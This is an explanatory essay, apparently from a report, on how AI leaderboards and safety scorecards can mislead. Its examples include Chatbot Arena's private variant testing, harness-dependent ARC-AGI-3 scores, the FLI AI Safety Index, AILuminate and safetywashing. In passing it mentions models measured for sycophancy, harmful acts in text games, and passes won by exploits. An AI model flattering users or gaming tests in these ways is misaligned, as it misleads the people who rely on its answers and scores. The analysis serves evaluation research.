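Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. The highest share of a day's matchups that any one model received was 34 percent for Google (52 of 152) and for OpenAI, but 3.3 percent for Reka, a small start-up (5 of 151). Sampling error cannot explain this tenfold difference, although taking the highest of many small daily samples does inflate the figures, as in a best-of-N result, and inflates Google's more because it had far more models than Reka.

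LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It now says that it reweights votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Even so, a company whose models appear more often gets more precise scores and sees more user prompts. By the study's estimate, OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

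To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, while the version trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps on prompts like Arena's, but it doesn't measure how far a model would rise on the live site.

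In its reply, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company behind the model had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), goes further by marking every score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, but it gives no number. It also provides a public list of retired models, as the study had recommended. A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

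Under both versions of the policy, companies can still test several variants, with no fixed maximum, and Arena shares the results only with the company. Arena has therefore not adopted the study's main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. New votes will remove the luck from a score if they replace the old ones. If 3,000 old votes are kept alongside 3,000 new ones, about half the luck remains. Arena doesn't specify in the policy whether it keeps the old votes.

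The tested model may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the listed Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that Meta released on Hugging Face. Under the current policy, a company that wants a score at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish.

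### The same questions under 26 settings

Two honest evaluators can also get different scores for the same model because they run the test differently. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and got much lower results than OpenAI had published. Reiter says OpenAI had altered the benchmark in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

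*There Is No Neutral Harness* tested such effects systematically by running 12 openly available models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks under 26 settings. The models, questions and decoding stayed the same throughout. In 24 of the settings, which combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, the model wrote its answer. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text and takes the most probable option as the model's answer.

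One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31 to 89 percent. Four models came first in at least one setting.

| Model | Rank in the reference setting | Settings won | Lead when first | Where it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 1 | 16 | 181.5 questions (median) | All 12 with plain or bracketed letters, 4 of 6 with an explicit instruction |
| qwen3-14b | 6 | 8 | 98.5 questions (median) | All 6 with digits, 2 of 6 with an explicit instruction |
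| llama3.3-70b | 2 | 1 | 1 question | Likelihood scoring |
| mixtral-8x7b | 11 | 1 | 3 questions | Likelihood scoring |

Two of the four winners came first under likelihood scoring, each by a tiny margin. Likelihood scoring very probably also produced gemma4-31b's 31 percent, because the model answered 41 percent of the questions correctly in all four written formats when the options were in their original order. Guessing would give 25 percent. Evaluation software often uses likelihood scoring by default, but someone who considers it unsuitable for chat models could reasonably drop both likelihood settings.

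Two possible winners would then remain, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether the options are labeled with letters or digits. Changing the labels changes first place under all six option orders, usually by a wide margin, even though few users would care about the difference. This is the study's most convincing result, but it does not show whether the digits affected which answers the models chose or only how they wrote them, because the records do not separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program could not read.

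The study's larger claim is that the order of neighbouring models "is not in the data". It calls an item stable for a model if the result is the same in all 26 settings, and fragile otherwise. On average, fragile items account for 95.7 percent of the lead between neighbours, but this definition makes a high figure almost inevitable. If one model knew every answer and another guessed at random in each setting, the guesser would be wrong in all 26 settings on only 0.75²⁶ of the items, or about two out of 3,679. The first model would lead by about 2,760 items, and 99.9 percent of that lead would count as fragile.

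Real models guess less randomly, but they have a milder form of the same problem. If the stronger model answers an item reliably and the weaker one does not, the weaker one's result will probably change with the setting, and the item counts as fragile. Neighbouring models share only 72 to 336 stable items, or 2 to 9 percent of the test, which leaves little room for them to differ on stable items. In the reference setting, mixtral-8x7b leads llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points, all from fragile items, yet it is ahead in all 26 settings.

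The study also reports how many settings reverse each pair, which is a better measure. Seven of the eleven neighbouring pairs change order in at least ten settings, and one of them does so in 21. Kendall's tau with the reference ranking averages 0.42 across the other settings, so about 29 percent of all pairs change order on average. The ranking clearly depends on the setting, but less than the 95.7 percent suggests.

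The same items also cause problems for compressed benchmarks. Items that better separated strong models from weak ones tended to be more sensitive to the setting, with a correlation of 0.28. The 100 most discriminating items were fragile for 96 percent of models on average, compared with 85 percent for all items. Part of this link is automatic, because an item that every model passes in every setting is stable but can't separate models. The effect on first place is small. The full test had four possible winners, a random set of 100 items had 5.1 on average, and the most discriminating set had 5.7, so most of the increase came from having fewer items.

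### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

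| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |

Both scores are correct. The first compares models using the same minimal interface. The second measures how well Astra plays with the tools its developer built for it, which may be more relevant to a customer who will use those tools. Neither condition is perfectly neutral, because a minimal interface can hold back a model that its developer trained to keep its reasoning, and an adapter makes the developer's software part of what the test measures. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and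 labels them on its leaderboard.

The labels matter because people compared scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness for both, Astra's lead is 55 points rather than 92.

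Sol would probably also have scored higher with the adapter's features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated the performance of the company's models because it did not retain reasoning or condense conversations. The Japanese version of OpenAI's Astra announcement gives the 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph without naming the harness there.

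The table also shows why a fair comparison requires similar computing budgets. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on reasoning effort. A company could therefore make a rival look much weaker by running its own model at maximum effort and the rival's at low effort.

Matching the effort labels may not be enough, because different developers' "high" settings may use different amounts of computation. Cost isn't a simple substitute for the labels either. Astra's best Standard score came from the cheapest of the six Standard runs, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. ARC Prize's reports are the most useful because they give a score and a cost for every setting, so readers can compare models at the same budget or see how much each model gains from a larger budget.

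### Missing results and different subsets

Readers can easily mistake a missing result for a weak one. Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on ARC-AGI-3 when Astra was released. Astra scored much higher than any rival with a published result, but nobody could tell from the leaderboard whether it was ahead of Fable 5.

When a ranking averages scores over several benchmarks, the way it handles missing results can decide the order. Suppose model A scores 80, 70 and 30 on three benchmarks, while model B scores 76 and 66 on the first two and has no result on the third. Averaging the available scores puts B ahead, 71 to 60. Averaging only the two benchmarks they share puts A ahead, 75 to 71. Counting the missing result as zero also puts A ahead, 60 to 47. Using only the shared benchmarks is usually fairest, though it ignores a test on which B might have done very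 well or very badly.

Companies can also choose which benchmark results to leave out. Suppose two equally good models differ only by chance on ten benchmarks, and the developer of one publishes only the five where its model does best relative to its rival. On average, its model will appear to lead by 0.74 standard deviations of the chance difference on a single benchmark. This is the same best-of-N effect, but the developer is selecting among benchmarks instead of variants.

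A leaderboard that looks complete can still average different models' results over different material. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Models that Arena had stopped showing kept scores based on the older mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from matchups by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

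In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the tasks changed, put the models in a different order. The simulation used extreme differences, with one model beating another 90 percent of the time on the first task and 20 percent on the second. It shows that retiring a model as tasks change can alter a ranking, but not how much this changed Arena's real ranking.

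Restricting a comparison to shared items avoids this mismatch but can leave out the most interesting items. ARC Prize reports that the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens than the Standard harness on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both solved. The comparison is fair for those games, but it excludes games that only one harness solved, so it gives little information about how much computation the hardest games require.

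Excluding items can be justified and still change the result. *There Is No Neutral Harness* included 679 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the reference setting, the correct answer to every one of these questions was listed first. The study therefore repeated its analysis without them, and the number of possible winners fell from four to three. Reporting both results lets readers judge how much the exclusion matters.

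Changing what a score counts can have a similar effect. In 2026, Arena redefined its score for how reliably models use the command line, so that a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. Many models shifted as a result, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### What to publish with a score

To make a score comparable, its publisher has to identify the exact model version, whether the public can use it, how many variants the company tested on the benchmark, and how it chose the one it reported. The publisher should also give the benchmark version, any excluded items, and how failures and missing results count toward the average. If a company leaves out a benchmark that its competitors report, it should say whether it skipped the test or withheld the score.

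The test conditions include the harness, the exact prompts, the scoring method, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the cost. *There Is No Neutral Harness* recommends disclosing the scoring method first, because it affected the results more than prompt format or option order did. It also recommends reporting a range over several settings, which would have shown the difference between letters and digits. Its advice to compare two models only on their shared stable items seems less useful, because that would discard most of the evidence even in the example of the guesser. Comparing them on all items in each setting keeps that evidence and still shows when the models' order changes.

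Publishing results for every item would let readers recalculate the average on a shared subset or with different exclusions, but it would not reveal variants that a company tested and withdrew. Only the company and the organisation that ran the test know about those variants, so one of them has to publish how many there were.

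## Aggregate safety scorecards

A safety scorecard combines several safety measures into one grade for a model or a company. Model and company grades can give very different impressions of the same developer. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 had the highest average of eight models in May 2026, at 0.98 out of 1. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July, Alibaba Cloud came sixth of nine companies, with a D-. Both results can be right because HELM Safety measures how a model responds to harmful or loaded prompts, while the Index also covers whether a company protects whistleblowers, lets outsiders test its models and has a plan for controlling more capable ones.

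Model scorecards also rank companies differently. The Index uses four of them as evidence. Alibaba ranks first on HELM Safety, Z.ai on Stanford's AIR-Bench, and Anthropic on the other two.

### How the Index grades a company

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator within a domain should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

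| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
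| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Each domain counts equally toward the overall score, even though domains contain between four and ten indicators. If the experts had weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four Governance indicators would make up 4.2 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators 1.7 percent.

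### Leaving out a domain or a reviewer

A change of one full grade in one domain moves the overall score by a sixth of a point, or about 0.17. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so OpenAI would have to gain about 2.3 grades in a single domain to match Anthropic's score.

The institute publishes domain scores only as letters, so an exact recalculation is impossible, but the letters still give a range for each score. For all nine companies, the average of the letter grades is 0.06 to 0.31 below the published overall score. The institute evidently rounds down, so a C+ can mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Subtracting the range for a domain's letter from the published total shows how large Anthropic's lead could be without that domain. The calculation also uses the institute's statement that Anthropic leads every domain except Risk Assessment, where OpenAI is ahead.

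| Domain left out | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Current Harms | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.32 to 0.46 |
| Existential Safety | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Governance | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Information Sharing | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Anthropic stays first in every case, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also keep their places. Changing the weights also has little effect at the top. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI would come first only if Risk Assessment had more than half of the total weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, by comparison, moderate reweighting often changed the leader.

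The lower places are less secure. Without Current Harms, xAI might rise from seventh to fifth. It certainly would if its unrounded score in that domain was below about 0.3, and it would not if the score was above about 0.6. Its published grade of F covers scores from 0 to 0.7.

Nobody outside the institute can repeat the exercise for reviewers, because their individual grades are confidential, but a rough limit is still possible. If all seven experts had graded every domain, removing one would put OpenAI first only if that expert had rated Anthropic about 2.7 grades higher than OpenAI on average across all six domains. If the same three experts had graded everything, a difference of 1.1 grades would be enough. Neither seems likely. Fifth and sixth place could swap more easily, because Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01. In a domain with four reviewers, one reviewer raising a company's grade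 from a D to a D+ would add 0.0125 to its overall score.

### Strength in one domain can offset failure in another

In an average, a point counts the same in every domain. A company with an A in four domains and an F in both Current Harms and Existential Safety would score 2.67, within a hundredth of a point of Anthropic's score. Anthropic's own grades include a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks.

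Equal weights also don't give domains equal influence on the ranking, because grades range from B to F in Governance but only from D+ to F in Existential Safety. Based on the letter grades, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from Governance (1.0 points before averaging), Current Harms (0.7), Information Sharing (0.6) and Safety Frameworks (0.4). Existential Safety contributes nothing to the lead, although the institute says it wants to highlight this domain.

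A minimum rule, which gives each company its lowest domain grade, prevents high grades in some domains from offsetting low grades in others. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies tie at F. Existential Safety is the lowest grade, or tied for the lowest, for all nine companies. The four indicators in that domain, out of 37 in total, would therefore determine the whole ranking, and a company with an F there could not raise its overall grade by improving in other domains.

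The geometric mean lets high grades offset low ones, but less easily than the ordinary average does. Raising Anthropic's Existential Safety grade from D+ to C+ would increase its geometric mean by 10 percent, while raising its Information Sharing grade from B+ to A+ would increase it by 4.5 percent. Either change would add 0.17 to the ordinary average. If an F counts as 0.35, the middle of its range, to avoid zeros, the geometric means are 2.45 for Anthropic, 2.05 for OpenAI, 1.87 for Google DeepMind and 0.99 for Meta.

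These are old problems in the design of economic and social indices. The standard reference is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008). It advises index designers to vary their main choices, such as the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the weights and the averaging rule, and to report how the ranks change. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) follows the handbook in scoring how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. It compares equal weights with a method called benefit of the doubt, which gives each organisation the weights that maximise its score, provided that no organisation would score above 1 with those weights.

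This method addresses the complaint that the weights are unfair to a particular company, but its scores are very generous. Wong and colleagues scored 39 organisations this way, and seven got a perfect 1, several of them with nearly all the weight on one measure.

The next table applies these alternatives to the Index. Apart from the published ranks, all the columns use the letter grades.

| Company | Published rank | Average of letters | Without Current Harms | Minimum | Geometric mean | Benefit of the doubt |
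|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 1= |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1= | 2 | 1= |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1= |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4= | 4 | 4= |
| Z.ai | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4= | 6 | 4= |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4= | 5 | 4= |
| xAI | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4= | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 8= | 4= | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 8= | 4= | 9 | 9 |

No method ranks another company above Anthropic, though two produce ties. Z.ai and Alibaba swap places even in a plain average of the letter grades, simply because rounding down lowers Z.ai's score more. It would be more accurate to call them level.

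This robustness covers only the last steps of the calculation. The same seven people looked at the same evidence in all these versions, so a bias in either would affect every column.

### Where the letter cut-offs fall

Most readers will remember the overall letter grade, which depends on how the Future of Life Institute converts the score. The main table gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C, 0.02 short of a C+, and marks it as a decline from the previous edition's C+. Another 0.12 points in one domain would have raised it to a C+. A later passage in the institute's report calls 2.28 a C+, which would be correct if scores were rounded to the nearest grade. The institute's web page describes a third scale, with whole letters only.

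| Company | Score | Published grade (rounded down) | Nearest grade | Whole letters, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

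One of the institute's main findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. The same scores could produce one, three or five failures, depending on where the cutoff is set. The cutoff does not affect the ranking, but saying that a company failed is a much stronger claim than saying that it came seventh.

### Missing answers and published documents

The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they are also the five highest-ranked companies.

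Replying to the survey can help a company directly, because taking part is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.07 to the overall score, seven times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The answers also give reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. But companies with better practices have more to report and more reason to reply, so the pattern doesn't show that replying caused the high ranks. Z.ai replied and still got an F for Governance. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the new edition, the first since the original for which it sent no answers. But that edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and xAI had a serious incident.

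Several other indicators reward signing or publishing something. A company can sign a commitment much faster than it can change how it tests models. Half of the Information Sharing indicators record whether a company took part in a voluntary scheme, answered the survey or endorsed a statement. Four companies have not published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute says signing relevant commitments raised their grades in that domain, although one reviewer called these commitments "generic".

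Counting documents still makes sense because outsiders can hold a company to a published rule and often have no other evidence. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In some cases, the experts also considered more than the documents. They rated the content of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Fixed weights would have made such judgments harder, but they would have let outsiders check the calculation.

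Missing data also affected the model benchmarks that the reviewers saw. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a HELM Safety average of 0.87, which is correct only if it leaves out a score of 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and Gemini's rank from joint fourth to seventh of eight. Leaving it out may be right, because guessing among BBQ's three answers would score about 0.33, and a zero suggests that the scorer could not parse the replies. But Mistral's 0.14 on the same test is also far below chance, and it is included. Without it, Mistral's average would be 0.81 instead of 0.67. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85, so it cannot be a weighted average of them.

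In a third case, a missing result reverses a ranking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, averages six benchmarks on which lower scores are better. Alibaba's model has no result for one of them, a test of attacks on AI agents on which most of the other models did badly.

| Company | Published average | Average of the five tests all have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 56.3 | 56.3 |
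| Google DeepMind | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek | 60.2 | 54.1 |

Alibaba ranks best of the three by published average but worst on the tests they all took. A reviewer called Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than expected, though nobody can tell how much this table contributed to that view. Meta's model had no results on the four benchmarks, so the experts had to grade the company's Current Harms on the other five indicators.

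### From prompts to a grade

The best-documented scorecard for models comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide, defamation and weapons of mass destruction. The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some are openly harmful requests, while others add a pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adjusts each prompt to the previous reply.

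A group of language models then judges whether each response violates the rules. MLCommons keeps the details of these judges secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score with a system that is not perfectly safe. Developers can practise on a second set of 12,000 prompts drawn from the same pool.

MLCommons converts the share of violating responses into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The top grade requires a share below 0.1 percent, or fewer than 12 responses in 12,000. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system.

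The marking is pass/fail, so all violations count the same. A system violates the standard if it explains how to make a nerve agent or if, under the rules for specialised advice, it tells someone where and when to vote without a disclaimer. Every hazard has 1,000 prompts, so all hazards have equal weight. A system that fails 12 percent of the prompts about weapons and none of the others has an overall failure rate of 1 percent, the same as a system that fails 1 percent of the prompts for every hazard.

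### One severe failure among many mild ones

In an invented example, system A gives 60 violating responses to 12,000 prompts, all of them missing disclaimers. System B gives 30, of which 29 are missing disclaimers and one is a usable recipe for a nerve agent. Their failure rates are 0.50 and 0.25 percent, so B looks twice as safe.

A severity-weighted score adds up

Σ sᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if response i violates the rules and 0 if it does not, and sᵢ is the severity of the violation. With a weight of 1 for a missing disclaimer and w for the recipe, A scores 60 and B scores 29 + w. B therefore looks worse as soon as w is above 31. At w = 1,000, the single recipe makes up 97 percent of B's total, and the removal count is one.

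The evaluator may want such a high weight share, because more disclaimers would not make up for giving out nerve-agent recipes. The Index experts seem to have reasoned this way about xAI. Its model's HELM Safety average equals Gemini's, and its CAIS average is third best of eight. But xAI's Grok system had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a massive scale, and the experts gave xAI an F for Current Harms. If xAI had received a C in that domain, as Google DeepMind did, it would have scored between about 0.87 and 0.98, enough to compete for fifth place.

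The drawback is that severe failures are rare, so the ranking becomes noisy. If A and B both produce one severe failure per 12,000 prompts on average, there is a 47 percent chance that exactly one will have a clean record on a given test. With a large w, that system would win easily by luck alone. A mistake by the automatic judge would have the same effect, so a person should check every response that carries a large weight.

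A perfect score can also miss rare failures. If a system passes all 1,000 prompts about weapons, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate still extends to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. A better estimate requires many more prompts about the worst hazards, and changing the weights in the scorecard can't make up for having too few.

An evaluator can report severe failures separately instead of adding them into a single score, or count a system's other results only if its severe failures stay within a set limit. Either way, nobody has to decide how many missing disclaimers are as bad as one harmful recipe, though somebody still has to decide which failures are severe.

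### Safety scores that follow capability

A model can also score well on safety tests because it is more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of capabilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a capability score. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

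| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful acts in text games | −0.50 |
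| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view | −0.67 |

Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability more closely than many capability tests follow each other. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents score gains that follow general capability as progress on safety. The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse. A scorecard that averages ETHICS with sycophancy hides both trends, because they partly cancel.

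The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, also improves when a model gets more answers right. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error on the same questions.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 0.40 as low. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0 to nearly 0.7, so the results are clearest for the highest and lowest correlations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a benchmark's correlation can change as developers work to improve their models' scores on it.

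A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone choosing a chatbot benefits from fewer false statements, whatever the reason for the improvement. The correlation is a bigger problem for a company scorecard, which is supposed to measure the effort a company puts into safety, because a company could raise its grade just by building a larger model. Comparing models of similar capability would help separate safety effort from capability.

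The argument has since influenced the Index. It includes the CAIS benchmarks because they have a low correlation with general capability, and the institute cites Ren and colleagues for this reason. The other three model benchmarks don't have to meet this condition. In 2026, one of the Index's experts also objected to "safety-washing" by companies that market their products as safer when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

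### A scorecard for benchmarks

The same design questions come up in grading the benchmarks themselves. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, introduced BenchRisk, which scores how well 26 benchmarks guard against 57 ways of misleading their users. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Precautions reduce one or both, and a benchmark earns the reduction in

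severity × likelihood

added up over all failure modes. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which lowers the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so it earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, which has no such restriction, earns nothing.

BenchRisk treats missing information in the opposite way from the CAIS average, giving a benchmark no credit for precautions that its public documents don't mention. This encourages authors to document what they do, but a well-run benchmark with poor documentation will score badly.

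Here too, preventing several minor problems can offset a failure to prevent a severe one. Fully preventing five problems of severity 0.2 adds as much to the score as fully preventing one of severity 1, which McGregor and colleagues define as the immediate and irreversible loss of a benchmark's usefulness. They limit this offsetting by reporting five dimensions separately, including correctness and longevity, and found that all 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one dimension.

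To test the scoring, five of the researchers independently assessed BBQ on all 196 possible precautions and agreed unanimously on 117. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is too much disagreement to support fine distinctions. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page, the top benchmark averages 0.706 and the second 0.593, but third and fourth place are only 0.001 apart.

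### The case for one grade

Given these problems, an evaluator could publish only the separate results, but few customers, journalists or legislators would read them. The full Index runs to well over a hundred pages and covers 37 indicators for nine companies, while anyone can understand that no company got more than a C+. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that a visible, comparable grade puts pressure on companies to do better.

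If a scorecard omits the overall grade, people can still combine the domain grades using weights of their own, and companies will choose weights that favour them. With only domain grades published, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all advertise a joint first place in Risk Assessment. An overall grade that the evaluator calculates by a rule announced in advance is harder to spin.

This argument is strongest when the order stays the same under other reasonable rules, as it does for the top four companies in the Index. It is much weaker for Z.ai and Alibaba, since a tie for fifth would have been more accurate. A single grade also doesn't help someone with a specific worry much. A government concerned about loss of control would learn more from the Existential Safety column, where the best grade is a D+, than from Anthropic's overall C+.

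## How to audit a ranking or a scorecard

An outsider can check a published ranking for most of these problems if the publisher releases every system's result on every item. Of the eight steps in the table, steps 1 to 4 and step 6 need only those results and the items' weights and groups. The others need the items themselves, access to the systems, or help from the companies.

| Step | Data needed | Calculation | A bad result |
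|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the item table | All marks, weights and groups | Recompute the published scores | The scores do not match |
| 2. Test the lead | Two systems' marks | Average difference ± 1.96 standard errors | The interval includes zero |
| 3. Find rank intervals | All systems' marks | Count the systems that are clearly better and clearly worse | Many systems could be first |
| 4. Remove items | Marks and weights | Removal count, and weight shares of the top 1, 5 and 10 items | A few items decide the order |
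| 5. Read items | Questions, answer key and outputs | Share of faulty items among each system's wins | The faults favour the leader |
| 6. Change the formula | Marks and weights | Scores under other averages and weights | A reasonable rule changes the leader |
| 7. Change the settings | Access to the systems | Share of settings that reverse each pair | The order depends on one setting |
| 8. Look for gaming | New items, transcripts, number of variants | Change in the lead, share of passes won by exploits, correction for variants | The lead disappears |

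In the first of two invented comparisons, systems A and B take 100 items. A alone solves 17, B alone solves 10, both solve 50 and neither solves 23, so A scores 67 percent and B scores 60 percent. In the second, they take 10,000 items. A alone solves 1,700, B alone solves 1,500, both solve 5,300 and neither solves the other 1,500, so A scores 70 percent and B scores 68 percent.

An item table has a row for each item and a column for each system's marks. It should also give each item's weight, the harness version, the run number and any group the item belongs to, such as questions about the same passage. The auditor first applies the publisher's formula to the table. If the results differ from the published scores, the publisher has probably excluded items, filled in missing results or changed the weights without saying so.

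### The standard error of a lead

For each item, subtract B's mark from A's to get the difference dᵢ, and let d̄ be the average difference. The standard error of the lead is

SE = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

and the 95 percent interval is d̄ ± 1.96 SE. In the first example, the standard error is 5.2 points and the interval runs from −3 to 17, so B could be the better system on questions like these. In the second, the standard error is 0.57 points. The lead is about 3.5 standard errors, and the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1.

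Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired formula over the usual one, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which combines the systems' separate standard errors. The usual formula gives 6.8 points in the first example because it ignores that the two systems tend to do well on the same items. In Miller's example with two fictional models, one model leads on two of three tests, but the other has the only significant lead, on the largest test.

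These formulas assume that the items are a random sample from a large population of similar questions. Few evaluators choose items that way, so the interval is at best a guide to how the systems would compare on other such questions.
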